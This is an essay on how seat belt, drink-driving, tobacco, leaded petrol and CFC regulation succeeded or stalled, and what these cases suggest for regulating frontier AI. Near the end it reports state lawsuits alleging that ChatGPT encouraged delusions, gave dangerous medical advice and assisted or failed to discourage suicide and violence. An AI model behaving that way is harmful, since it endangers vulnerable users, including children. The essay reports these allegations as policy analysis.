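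Public acceptance mattered more to whether the laws lasted. Voters in Massachusetts and Nebraska repealed their seat belt laws in 1986. Massachusetts passed another, and its voters upheld it in 1994, after a decade in which belt use had become much more common nationwide. Other changes, including more comfortable belts, may have helped, but the laws seem to have created some of the support that later protected them.

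New Hampshire, which does not require adults to wear seat belts, offers a rough test of how people behave without a rule. About 70% of drivers there wear belts, which is low for the United States but five times the national rate before the first state laws. Social norms do not explain all of the increase, because cars now have better reminders and residents often drive in neighbouring states that fine people for not wearing belts. But so large a change is hard to explain without some spread of habits and expectations.

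### Drink-driving after 1980

Every state already banned drunk driving in 1980, but penalties were often light and many people treated a conviction as bad luck. That year a drunk driver with previous convictions killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter in California, and Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD). Its members told their stories to reporters, watched how judges handled cases, and lobbied legislators. In Wilson's terms, they were policy entrepreneurs. Bereaved parents had far more at stake than ordinary voters, so they were less tempted to leave the work to others.

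States passed hundreds of new drink-driving laws during the 1980s. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Restaurants and alcohol companies later fought a lower blood-alcohol limit of 0.08%, while brewers paid for advertisements urging customers to drink responsibly. Like the carmakers, they found education easier to support than a stricter rule. In 2000 Congress nevertheless pressed all the states to adopt the lower limit.

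Norms changed at the same time. Advertisements told people to stop their friends from driving drunk, and from 1988 researchers at Harvard persuaded television producers to write designated drivers into popular shows. Unlike the early seat belt commercials, these messages asked people to act on disapproval of drunk driving that many already felt. McAdams's theory predicts that a law and a norm will strengthen each other in that situation.

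Deaths in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level above 0.08% fell from about 21,000 in 1982 to about 13,400 in 1994, or from 48% of all road deaths to 33%. Government roadside surveys found that the share of weekend night-time drivers above that limit fell from 7.5% in 1973 to 1.5% in 2013–14. But crashes involving these drivers still accounted for about 30% of road deaths in 2023. The people who still drive drunk may be those who care least about disapproval, including some who are dependent on alcohol.

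It is unclear how much of the decline the movement caused. The population was ageing and Americans were drinking less, both of which would have reduced drunk driving anyway. The effect of the drinking age is easier to isolate, because states changed it at different times. Shults, Elder and colleagues (2001) reviewed studies of these changes and found that raising the age typically reduced crashes by about 16% among the young people affected. There is no comparable estimate for the effect of social disapproval, and MADD did so much to change both laws and attitudes that separating their effects may be impossible.

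### Which came first, the law or the norm?

Seat belt laws came before the norm of wearing belts. When New York passed its law in 1984, only about one American in seven wore a belt. Enforcement led more people to wear belts, and they then came to expect it of one another. With drink-driving, law and norms alternated. A weakly enforced law came first, followed by a movement against drink-driving, and then stricter laws and stronger disapproval came together.

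The history of seat belt laws counts against the view that education must prepare the public before a legislature acts. In 1976 the governor of Montana described a state policy that 80% of people should already follow a traffic rule before it became law. Even in 2002, after nearly two decades of belt laws, national seat belt use was still below 80%.

But the interlock shows that legislators can't ignore the public either. Americans didn't need to welcome a rule in advance, but their opposition had to be mild enough for the rule to survive until they got used to it. A driver who forgot to buckle up would probably escape a fine, whereas the interlock allowed no exceptions, so its opponents had to put up with it every morning.

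The danger of such a backlash is smaller when a rule requires little of the public. An air bag works whether or not the driver approves of it, and only the few companies that make cars have to comply with an air bag rule. Rules on frontier AI development are more like that rule than a seat belt law, though they could still anger the public if they delayed a model that people wanted. Even air bags required some public education. Early ones inflated with enough force to kill small children, so officials and carmakers had to persuade parents to seat children in the back.

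## How was tobacco regulated against so strong a lobby?

Major studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but American tobacco companies kept Congress from giving any agency power over how they made cigarettes until 2009. By then the share of adults who smoked had halved. Much of the pressure that reduced smoking came through channels where the companies' lobbyists were weaker than in Congress, such as city councils, ballot measures and courts.

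### From the cancer studies to the 2009 law

In 1950, researchers in the United States and Britain separately compared lung cancer patients with patients who had other illnesses. In the British study, by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it.

| Date | Event | Years since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Tobacco companies publish the "Frank Statement", which disputes the link with cancer | 4 |
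| 1964 | The US Surgeon General reports that smoking causes lung cancer | 14 |
| 1966 | A 1965 law puts a mild warning on cigarette packs and bars states from requiring others | 16 |
| 1971 | A federal ban ends cigarette advertising on television and radio | 21 |
| 1998 | The companies settle lawsuits with 46 states | 48 |
| 2001 | 3,292 municipalities have local limits on smoking | 51 |
| 2003 | Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopt a tobacco treaty | 53 |
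| 2009 | Congress gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco | 59 |

In 1965, 42.4% of American adults smoked, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026). The rate fell to about 24% in 1998 and 21% in 2009. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives the latest official estimate, 9.1% for 2025. Other products have kept the industry in business. The American Hospital Association's *Cigarette smoking rate drops to record low 9.9%* reports that in 2024, 47.7 million adults, or 18.8%, used at least one tobacco product, counting cigars and e-cigarettes.

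### How the companies delayed regulation

The tobacco companies first agreed on a joint response. In December 1953 their chief executives met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them to fund science instead of avoiding it. A few weeks later they published the "Frank Statement" in 448 newspapers, telling smokers that nobody had proved that cigarettes caused cancer and promising to pay for research. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes that Hill & Knowlton ran the new research body, whose offices were one floor below its own.

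In a 1989 survey of scientists whom the tobacco industry had funded, only about one in six said their work concerned smoking and health. The companies also promoted studies of asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial distraction". Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so these studies could be sound and still draw attention away from cigarettes. Yet in 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. A 1972 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a court opinion quoted by SourceWatch.

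The companies also tried to choose who would regulate them. After the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, planned to require warnings on packs and in advertisements. The industry's lobbyist, former senator Earle Clements, took the matter to Congress instead. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he thought elected politicians would be easier to lobby than an appointed commission.

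The result was the 1965 labelling law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009). The law required packs to say that smoking "may be hazardous", but it barred states from requiring any other health statement on them and barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. A South Dakota bill would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Congress said it wanted to protect commerce from "diverse, non-uniform, and confusing" rules.

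When the limit on the FTC was about to expire, the commission tried again, and Congress extended the limit to 1971. Congress also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on cigarette advertising for health reasons. The Supreme Court relied on this wording 32 years later, in 2001, to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertisements within 1,000 feet of a school or playground.

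Even the ban on broadcast advertising was only a partial defeat for the tobacco companies. From 1967, federal regulators required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% between 1967 and 1970. The ban removed the commercials, but it also ended the stations' duty to air the anti-smoking messages, and by 1973 consumption had risen by about 4%. Other changes in those years may have contributed to the rise, but the companies had offered to stop broadcast advertising voluntarily, which suggests that they were willing to give up their commercials if the anti-smoking messages also ended.

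In Britain the tobacco companies relied on voluntary agreements. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes a 1972 agreement under which packs could carry "health hints" such as "leave a long stub". Warnings became compulsory only in 1991, when they covered 6% of the pack. A 1989 planning document shows that the industry knew such agreements didn't work and valued them as a way to prevent binding rules.

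Where an American agency did act, the companies slowed it down. Philip Morris pursued what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy against the Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

### Why towns were harder to lobby

While Congress protected the industry, local governments began to restrict smoking in restaurants and workplaces. *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, 2017) quotes Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, as saying, "We could never win at the local level." A few firms can easily concentrate on one fight in Washington, but they lose that advantage when they have to fight hundreds of local ones. Council members also meet their voters in shops and at school gates, and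 a donation from a distant company may hurt them more than it helps.

The companies responded by asking state legislatures to take away towns' power to make smoke-free rules. The advocacy group Corporate Accountability counts seven state laws preempting such local rules between 1986 and 1991, ten more in the next five years, and seven from 1997 to 2008.

Mowery, Babb and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*, compared the 18 states that preempted local smoking restrictions at the end of 2001 with the rest. States with preemption averaged 35 local ordinances and the others 81, but the numbers varied so much within each group that the difference could have been chance. Smokers in states with preemption were less likely to support smoke-free places, after the researchers accounted for cigarette taxes, region and anti-smoking budgets. They suggest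 that local debates and experience of smoke-free places change minds, and that preemption deprived people of both. Another possible explanation is that legislators found preemption easier to pass where smokers were already more hostile to restrictions. Nine states later repealed all or part of their preemption, starting with Delaware in 2002.

### Lawsuits and the companies' own documents

Smokers and their families began suing tobacco companies in 1954 and won almost nothing for about forty years. The companies argued that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them. In 1994 Mississippi sued for the money it had spent treating sick smokers. The companies' defence was much weaker against a state, which had not chosen to take those risks. Other states then filed similar suits.

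In the same year a researcher received a box of leaked papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and lawsuits soon forced the release of far more. Minnesota's lawyers obtained tens of millions of pages and insisted that the public be able to read them. The papers showed that companies had known for decades that their product was addictive and caused cancer. They also provided evidence of intent, which researchers can rarely obtain and which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

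The contrast between Congress and the courts was clearest in 1998. The companies had agreed to a national settlement that needed an act of Congress, but when the bill became tougher, they spent about $40 million on advertising against it. In June, 57 senators voted to move it forward, three short of the 60 needed. The companies still settled with 46 states in November, because the bill's defeat had not ended the lawsuits.

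Under the settlement, the tobacco companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* gives $246 billion, which includes about $40 billion for four states that had settled earlier. The agreement also banned cigarette billboards and dissolved three industry research bodies, including the one founded after the Plaza Hotel meeting. The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers by raising prices.

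Public attitudes helped too. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes Philip Morris's change of tactics in the late 1990s to "unprecedented legal losses and plummeting public opinion". By then three in four adults didn't smoke, so suing a tobacco company was politically advantageous for an elected attorney general.

The documents also influenced the WHO treaty, which 181 countries have ratified, according to *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation*. The United States has not ratified it. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry. Under its guidelines, officials should meet companies only when necessary, disclose those meetings, and refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements. Gilmore and her co-authors consider Article 5.3 essential to later progress, but report that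 companies get around it by using front groups and approaching ministries that know little about it.

### Why Philip Morris wanted the 2009 law

President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 22 June 2009 and said it had passed despite decades of industry lobbying. The Washington Examiner's *Obama vs Reality on tobacco regulation* (2009) called this "supremely misleading", because the company that sold most of the country's cigarettes had supported the bill for years.

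Philip Morris's internal papers show that it supported FDA regulation partly because its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. Executives thought that accepting regulation would make the company look responsible and help it in court. Ruth Malone, who studied these papers at the University of California, San Francisco, pointed to another possible benefit. As UCSF (2005) reports, the company's own research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. Competition probably mattered too. Limits on advertising and new products do the least harm to the firm with the best-known brand, and Philip Morris's main rivals opposed the bill.

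Public health experts disagreed about the law. Henry Waxman, who led the bill in the House, called it the "last gasp" of the industry's effort to put profit before health in The Washington Times (2009). *Compromise or Capitulation?* objected that the law preempted state and local standards for the product itself and its procedures would invite years of lawsuits. The law also stopped the FDA from removing all nicotine from cigarettes and exempted menthol from the ban on flavours.

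The warning about lawsuits proved right. The law required picture warnings covering half of each side of the pack. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, a court struck down the first set in 2012, and the companies were still winning postponements of the second in December 2022. But the law also gave states back some power over where and when companies could advertise, and it banned misleading terms such as "light". In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks more like weak capture than strong capture, since the public kept some benefit from the law even though the largest company it targeted had helped to shape it.

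Smoking has more than halved since 2009, but the decline isn't all due to the law. Congress also raised the federal cigarette tax by 62 cents a pack that year, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes.

### What reduced smoking?

Fortune (2026) attributes the long decline in smoking to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, public education and changed social attitudes. Their effects are difficult to separate because they often came together. In 1988, for example, California voters approved a tax of 25 cents a pack despite an industry campaign that cost about $21 million, and the state spent part of the revenue on anti-smoking advertisements.

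The evidence is strongest for raising prices. In 2012 the Community Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises US health officials, reviewed the research and estimated that a 20% price rise cuts tobacco consumption by about 10%. The share of adults who use tobacco falls by less, about 3.6%, because many people cut down without quitting. On these figures, a town with 1,000 adult smokers would have about 36 fewer after a 20% price rise.

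Smoke-free workplaces also seem to reduce smoking. *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour* (Fichtenberg and Glantz, 2002) combined 26 studies and found that the share of employees who smoked fell by 3.8 percentage points, while those who kept smoking had about three fewer cigarettes a day. A 2016 review by Frazer and colleagues found good evidence that national smoking bans improved heart health, but inconsistent evidence that they reduced smoking.

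*The Brazil SimSmoke Policy Simulation Model* (Levy, de Almeida and Szklo, 2012) estimated how much each policy contributed to the fall in smoking in Brazil after 1989. It attributed almost half of the effect to higher prices, 14% each to smoke-free laws and limits on marketing, and 6% to anti-smoking campaigns. These shares come from a computer model that takes the size of each policy's effect from earlier studies, so any errors in those studies would affect the shares too.

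The effect of norms is the hardest to measure. Alamar and Glantz (2006) estimated in *Effect of Increased Social Unacceptability of Cigarette Smoking* that if people in every state disapproved of smoking as much as Californians did, Americans would smoke about 15% fewer cigarettes. But some of that disapproval came from California's laws and advertisements. When a smoke-free law makes smokers stand outside, people come to see smoking as a nuisance, and voters then accept the next law more easily. Any division of the credit between laws and norms is therefore partly arbitrary.

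### Two campaigns for teenagers

Education made a clear difference in at least one case. The 1998 settlement paid for an independent foundation, which began a national campaign called "truth" in 2000. One of its commercials showed young people piling up body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters. The campaign focused mainly on how companies had deceived teenagers, with little about whether they should smoke.

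Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared parts of the country where more or fewer of these commercials aired. Smoking among American students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of that decline, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. The study accounted for differences in cigarette prices and student background, but it wasn't a randomised trial.

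Philip Morris ran its own advertisements with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke." Farrelly and colleagues (2002) found in a survey that teenagers who had seen them did not generally have stronger anti-tobacco views and were more open to smoking. The company also ran advertisements telling parents to talk to their children about smoking. Wakefield and colleagues (2006) studied more than 100,000 students and found that older teenagers with more exposure to the industry's advertisements for parents thought smoking less harmful and were more likely to have smoked in the past month.

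*Harmful Marketing* describes a campaign for parents that the tobacco industry ran in states considering limits on tobacco marketing, to reassure politicians that no such limits were necessary. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, trace Philip Morris's youth programmes to similar worries about regulation.

These studies can't fully separate the sponsor's effect from the message's, because the two campaigns told teenagers different things. But the sponsor largely decided the message. Philip Morris would never have paid for an ad showing body bags outside its own headquarters, and attacking the industry seems to be what persuaded teenagers. Carmakers and brewers had also preferred education to stricter rules, so a company's offer to educate the public deserves some suspicion, especially when a bill is pending.

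### How far the comparison with AI goes

The history of preemption is the closest parallel. In 1965 tobacco companies said they could not do business nationally under differing state rules, which is the main argument for federal preemption of state AI laws today. Congress gave them a weak national rule and barred states from going further, and the companies were still benefiting decades after the science became overwhelming. This is a good reason to prefer a federal floor, or at least a preemption clause that expires.

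The debates over tobacco and AI also share an argument about evidence, and AI companies also fund much of the research on their own products. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and compares this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised SB 1047 for its emphasis on hypothetical risks. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but the same argument can be wrong about one product and reasonable about another. By 1965 the Surgeon General's advisers had reviewed thousands of articles on smoking, whereas in 2024 no frontier model had caused a disaster of the kind SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues, who also draw lessons from tobacco, say they do not assume that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies.

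This difference in evidence affects what regulators can do. Epidemiologists could count lung cancer deaths among smokers and non-smokers, and states could calculate their hospital bills, but nobody can measure the harm from an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Cigarettes are also a consumer product with little social benefit. A cigarette tax works because any fall in smoking is a gain, whereas few people want to reduce the use of AI in general. Social disapproval can change what individual smokers do, but chatbot users don't decide how a developer tests its next model. A town council can ban smoking in restaurants but has no practical way to audit a frontier developer, so cities can't help regulate frontier AI as they helped regulate tobacco.

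Article 5.3 is harder to apply to AI than its supporters suggest. Gilmore and her co-authors argue that every company has a conflict of interest over rules that affect its profits, so companies should not help write policy, though officials may consult them about carrying it out. Officials could understand the danger of cigarettes without the companies' help, but frontier developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, so officials who refused to speak to them might require the wrong tests. Publishing a record of every meeting would be easier to adopt and would still show who had asked for what.

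The greatest difference between tobacco and frontier AI may be how fast the product changes. The 16-year delay before the first warning label did smokers great harm, but cigarettes barely changed while governments decided what to do, whereas frontier AI developers release new models every few months.

### Can the courts do the same for AI?

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, four months after Florida did. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

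As in the tobacco cases, elected state attorneys general are using general laws against deception, so they don't have to wait for a new statute. These laws can also survive federal preemption. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal cigarette law blocked some claims about inadequate warnings in advertisements but not claims that companies had lied.

The FTC has also opened an inquiry. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

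Internal documents obtained through lawsuits against AI companies may matter more than any fine. If they showed that a company's safety staff had warned against releasing a model and managers had overruled them, legislators would have better evidence than executives usually volunteer at a hearing. But the documents would have to be made public, as Minnesota insisted in its 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies. A confidential settlement with OpenAI could keep them secret.

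The states' suits mainly concern harm to people who talked to a chatbot, and they may do little about biological weapons or loss of control. But a suit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in November asks a California court to block further work on the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. No court ever imposed anything as strict on the tobacco companies, which still sell cigarettes legally. Courts are generally better at making companies pay for past harm than at preventing it, which is a serious limitation if the harm is a catastrophe.

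Lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Tobacco companies had lawyers control some of their research so that they could hide the findings. More recently, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report, four Meta employees alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using its virtual reality products. An AI company that fears a lawsuit might likewise decide not to run a test whose result could be used against it in court, unless a law required the test.

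Lobbyists could still affect these cases. When the FTC planned to require cigarette warnings, tobacco companies persuaded Congress in 1965 to restrain the commission. AI companies could ask Congress to limit the FTC or the states in the same way, but Congress would probably be harder to persuade while parents are describing their children's deaths in court.

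## Can regulation succeed without a change in public culture?

Reducing smoking required millions of people to change their habits. Taking lead out of petrol and protecting the ozone layer required much less of the public, because governments could regulate the companies that made the harmful products while people kept their cars and refrigerators. These two cases are therefore a fair test of the claim that regulation fails unless education and social norms change with it.

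### How lead stayed in petrol for fifty years

Oil refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the early 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and the US Surgeon General called a hearing for 20 May 1925. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a warning that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, gave a month before the hearing. He expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

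The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had founded to sell the additive, suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee examined 252 men over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and asked for further research, most of which the government left to the industry. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading expert for about four decades and ran an industry-funded laboratory. He held that some lead in the body was natural and harmless, and that critics had to prove otherwise. Few could, because hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to study the question.

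Kehoe's view was still influential in 1972, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in petrol to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* reports that the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists willing to support it in public.

### Catalytic converters and a court ruling

The first effective rule against leaded petrol was meant to protect catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90%, and they chose to do it with converters, which lead ruins. The EPA therefore required cars with converters to use unleaded petrol, starting with the 1975 models. It also made petrol stations sell unleaded, and required these cars to have a fuel inlet that only an unleaded nozzle would fit. General Motors had less reason to defend lead by then,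 because it had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, as *Ethyl lead gas history* notes.

The rule to protect people's health took longer. The campaign group NRDC sued to make the EPA finish it, and the group's *Getting the Lead Out of Gasoline Around the Globe* counts the fight among its first big victories. Ethyl then sued to stop the rule, arguing that the agency had to prove that lead from petrol had actually harmed people. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had defended, ruling 5–4 that a significant risk of harm was enough, even if the evidence was uncertain.

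Oil companies also told the EPA that limits on lead would make petrol unaffordable and leave them no money to look for oil, according to the environmental group EDF (2011). The EPA later estimated that replacing lead cost less than two cents a gallon.

### Why some refiners came to support the limits

In 1981 the Reagan administration began a review that was widely expected to weaken the limits on lead in petrol. Makers of lead additives wanted weaker limits, and most refiners did too at first. Instead, the EPA tightened the limits in 1982. According to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*, many refiners changed sides because the public firmly opposed weakening the rules and because refiners that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol did not want competitors to escape the same expense. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) adds that new evidence from government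 health scientists made the plan to weaken the limits hard to defend.

Small refiners still found the limits expensive, so the EPA let refiners trade the right to use lead. Suppose two refiners each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol when the limit was 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. If the larger one used only 0.6 grams per gallon, it could sell the right to use its remaining 50 million grams to the smaller one, which could then use 1.6 grams per gallon. At a cent a gram, slightly more than early trades typically cost, the smaller refiner would pay $500,000. Total lead use would stay the same, but the refiner that could cut lead more cheaply would make the larger cut.

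The EPA then studied a much lower limit of 0.1 grams. Newell and Rogers report its estimates for 1986, in 1983 dollars.

| Effect of the 0.1-gram limit in 1986 | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Medical care and remedial teaching that children would no longer need | $600 million |
| Less damage from other exhaust pollutants | $222 million |
| Cheaper vehicle maintenance | $900 million |
| Better fuel economy | $200 million |
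| Fewer cases of high blood pressure, heart attacks and strokes | Over $5 billion |
| **Cost to refiners and drivers** | **$608 million** |

The estimate for blood pressure relied on newer research, but the other benefits alone came to about three times the cost. The estimate for children was conservative, since it covered only medical and teaching costs for those with the most lead in their blood. The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams during 1985 and to 0.1 at the start of 1986. A complete ban followed in 1996, when hardly any leaded petrol remained.

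National health surveys found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. The main reason was the fall in petrol lead, although manufacturers also stopped sealing food cans with lead. Newell and Rogers attribute about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refiners. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol, which was also a result of regulation.

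Enforcement had problems. The limits applied to lead per gallon, so anyone who mixed alcohol into leaded petrol lowered the average and earned lead rights to sell. About 600 such blenders were soon sending the EPA reports full of errors, and a few may have sold invalid rights and disappeared. The agency could still check refiners' reported lead use against additive makers' sales records.

More than 100 other countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations began a campaign against it. One remaining manufacturer, Innospec, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing Indonesian officials to keep buying its additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

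### The aerosol ban

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. One chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction does not use it up.

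DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and said that industries related to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) conclude in *There's Money in the Air* that consumers moved faster than the government. In 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other brands followed. According to Smith (1998), American CFC sales fell from a peak in 1973, five years before the government banned most aerosol uses.

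This is the best evidence in either case for the view that public attitudes must change first. But consumers gave up very little, since they could buy a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant at about the same price. Their change of habit also didn't reduce the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foam or electronics. By the mid-1980s, growth in those uses had more than replaced the CFCs that Americans had stopped spraying.

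### Why DuPont changed its position

In the early 1980s DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes for CFCs. New studies had suggested that ozone loss would be small, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making them.

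DuPont said it had followed the science. The timing supports this, since the company announced the phase-out within a week of a major report that found ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too. But DuPont also had commercial reasons. CFCs were cheap, earned low profits and made up only about 2% of its sales. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and that few other companies could make them. Customers would pay those prices only if governments removed CFCs from the market. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division in 1988 on the chance of "a billion-pound market".

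DuPont also feared a stricter American law. In 1986, EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC emissions would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont preferred a treaty, which would also bind European companies, because they had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban and gained market share.

Two other popular explanations are weaker. One is that DuPont's patents on CFCs were about to expire, but Smith's timeline shows that they had expired in the 1940s. The other is that the industry already had substitutes ready. DuPont had patented a way of making one promising chemical in 1980, but *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) found that few patents mentioned any of the 14 leading substitutes before 1987. Patents mentioning them then rose by 135% to 400%, depending on the method, compared with those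 for similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. The increase was gradual, over several years, whereas patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed the treaty if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

Both the chance of profit and the threat of regulation probably explain DuPont's decision. DuPont had known about possible CFC substitutes since the late 1970s, but dropped the research when regulation seemed unlikely and revived it when a rule was coming. The expected profits were also less secure than they looked. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's new chemicals, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs.

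### The fund for poorer countries and the ozone layer today

The 1987 Montreal Protocol would not have been enough, because it left half of CFC use in place and poorer countries had little reason to join. Those countries argued that rich countries consumed over 80% of CFCs and had caused the problem. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch from CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually ratified it.

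The fund now mainly helps countries reduce hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that experts estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that governments approved $695 million in November 2026.

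Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty bans. In 2022, the UN's scientific panel forecast that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The Antarctic hole still varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the US agency that helps to measure the hole, attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusually strong polar winds and says that recovery is still on track.

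The treaty also exempts banned substances that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators expected this use to decline and very little to leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% of the material leaks instead of the assumed 0.5%. The leaks could delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

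### Did either success need a change in culture?

Leaded petrol is strong evidence against the claim that regulation always fails without education and norms. The rules worked without requiring drivers to understand lead poisoning or disapprove of anyone who caused it. Some drivers even undermined the rules by putting leaded petrol, which was about seven cents a gallon cheaper, into cars with catalytic converters. The 1986 limit took nearly all the lead out of the cheaper fuel, so each tankful did far less damage even if no campaign persuaded these drivers to stop.

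The ozone case is less clear, because consumers turned against aerosols before the ban. But Dugoua found that patents rose about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered as for other substitutes, so consumer pressure probably did not drive the later research. People also did not need to understand the problem well. Bostrom and colleagues (1994) interviewed Americans about climate change and found that many confused it with the ozone hole.

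Both successes involved public pressure, however. Public opinion helped to save the lead limits in 1982, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the frightening image of a "hole" drew attention that a gradual decline never could have. Scientists and campaigners also played a large part, through work such as Molina and Rowland's theory and NRDC's lawsuit. Someone therefore has to understand the danger and press the government to act. Few people on either side of the argument would deny this, and it is a much weaker condition than a change in public culture.

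### Which of these advantages does frontier AI have?

Four features made it easier to regulate the producers of lead and CFCs, and frontier AI has only some of them.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few producers** | About 250 US refineries and a few additive makers | A few large chemical companies | Yes, though others can copy released models |
| **Measurable output** | Grams of lead | Tonnes of each chemical | Computing power, but not danger |
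| **Substitutes** | Other additives and better refining | Pump sprays, then new chemicals | No general substitute |
| **Firms that gain** | Large refiners | DuPont and its largest rivals | Some developers and evaluators |

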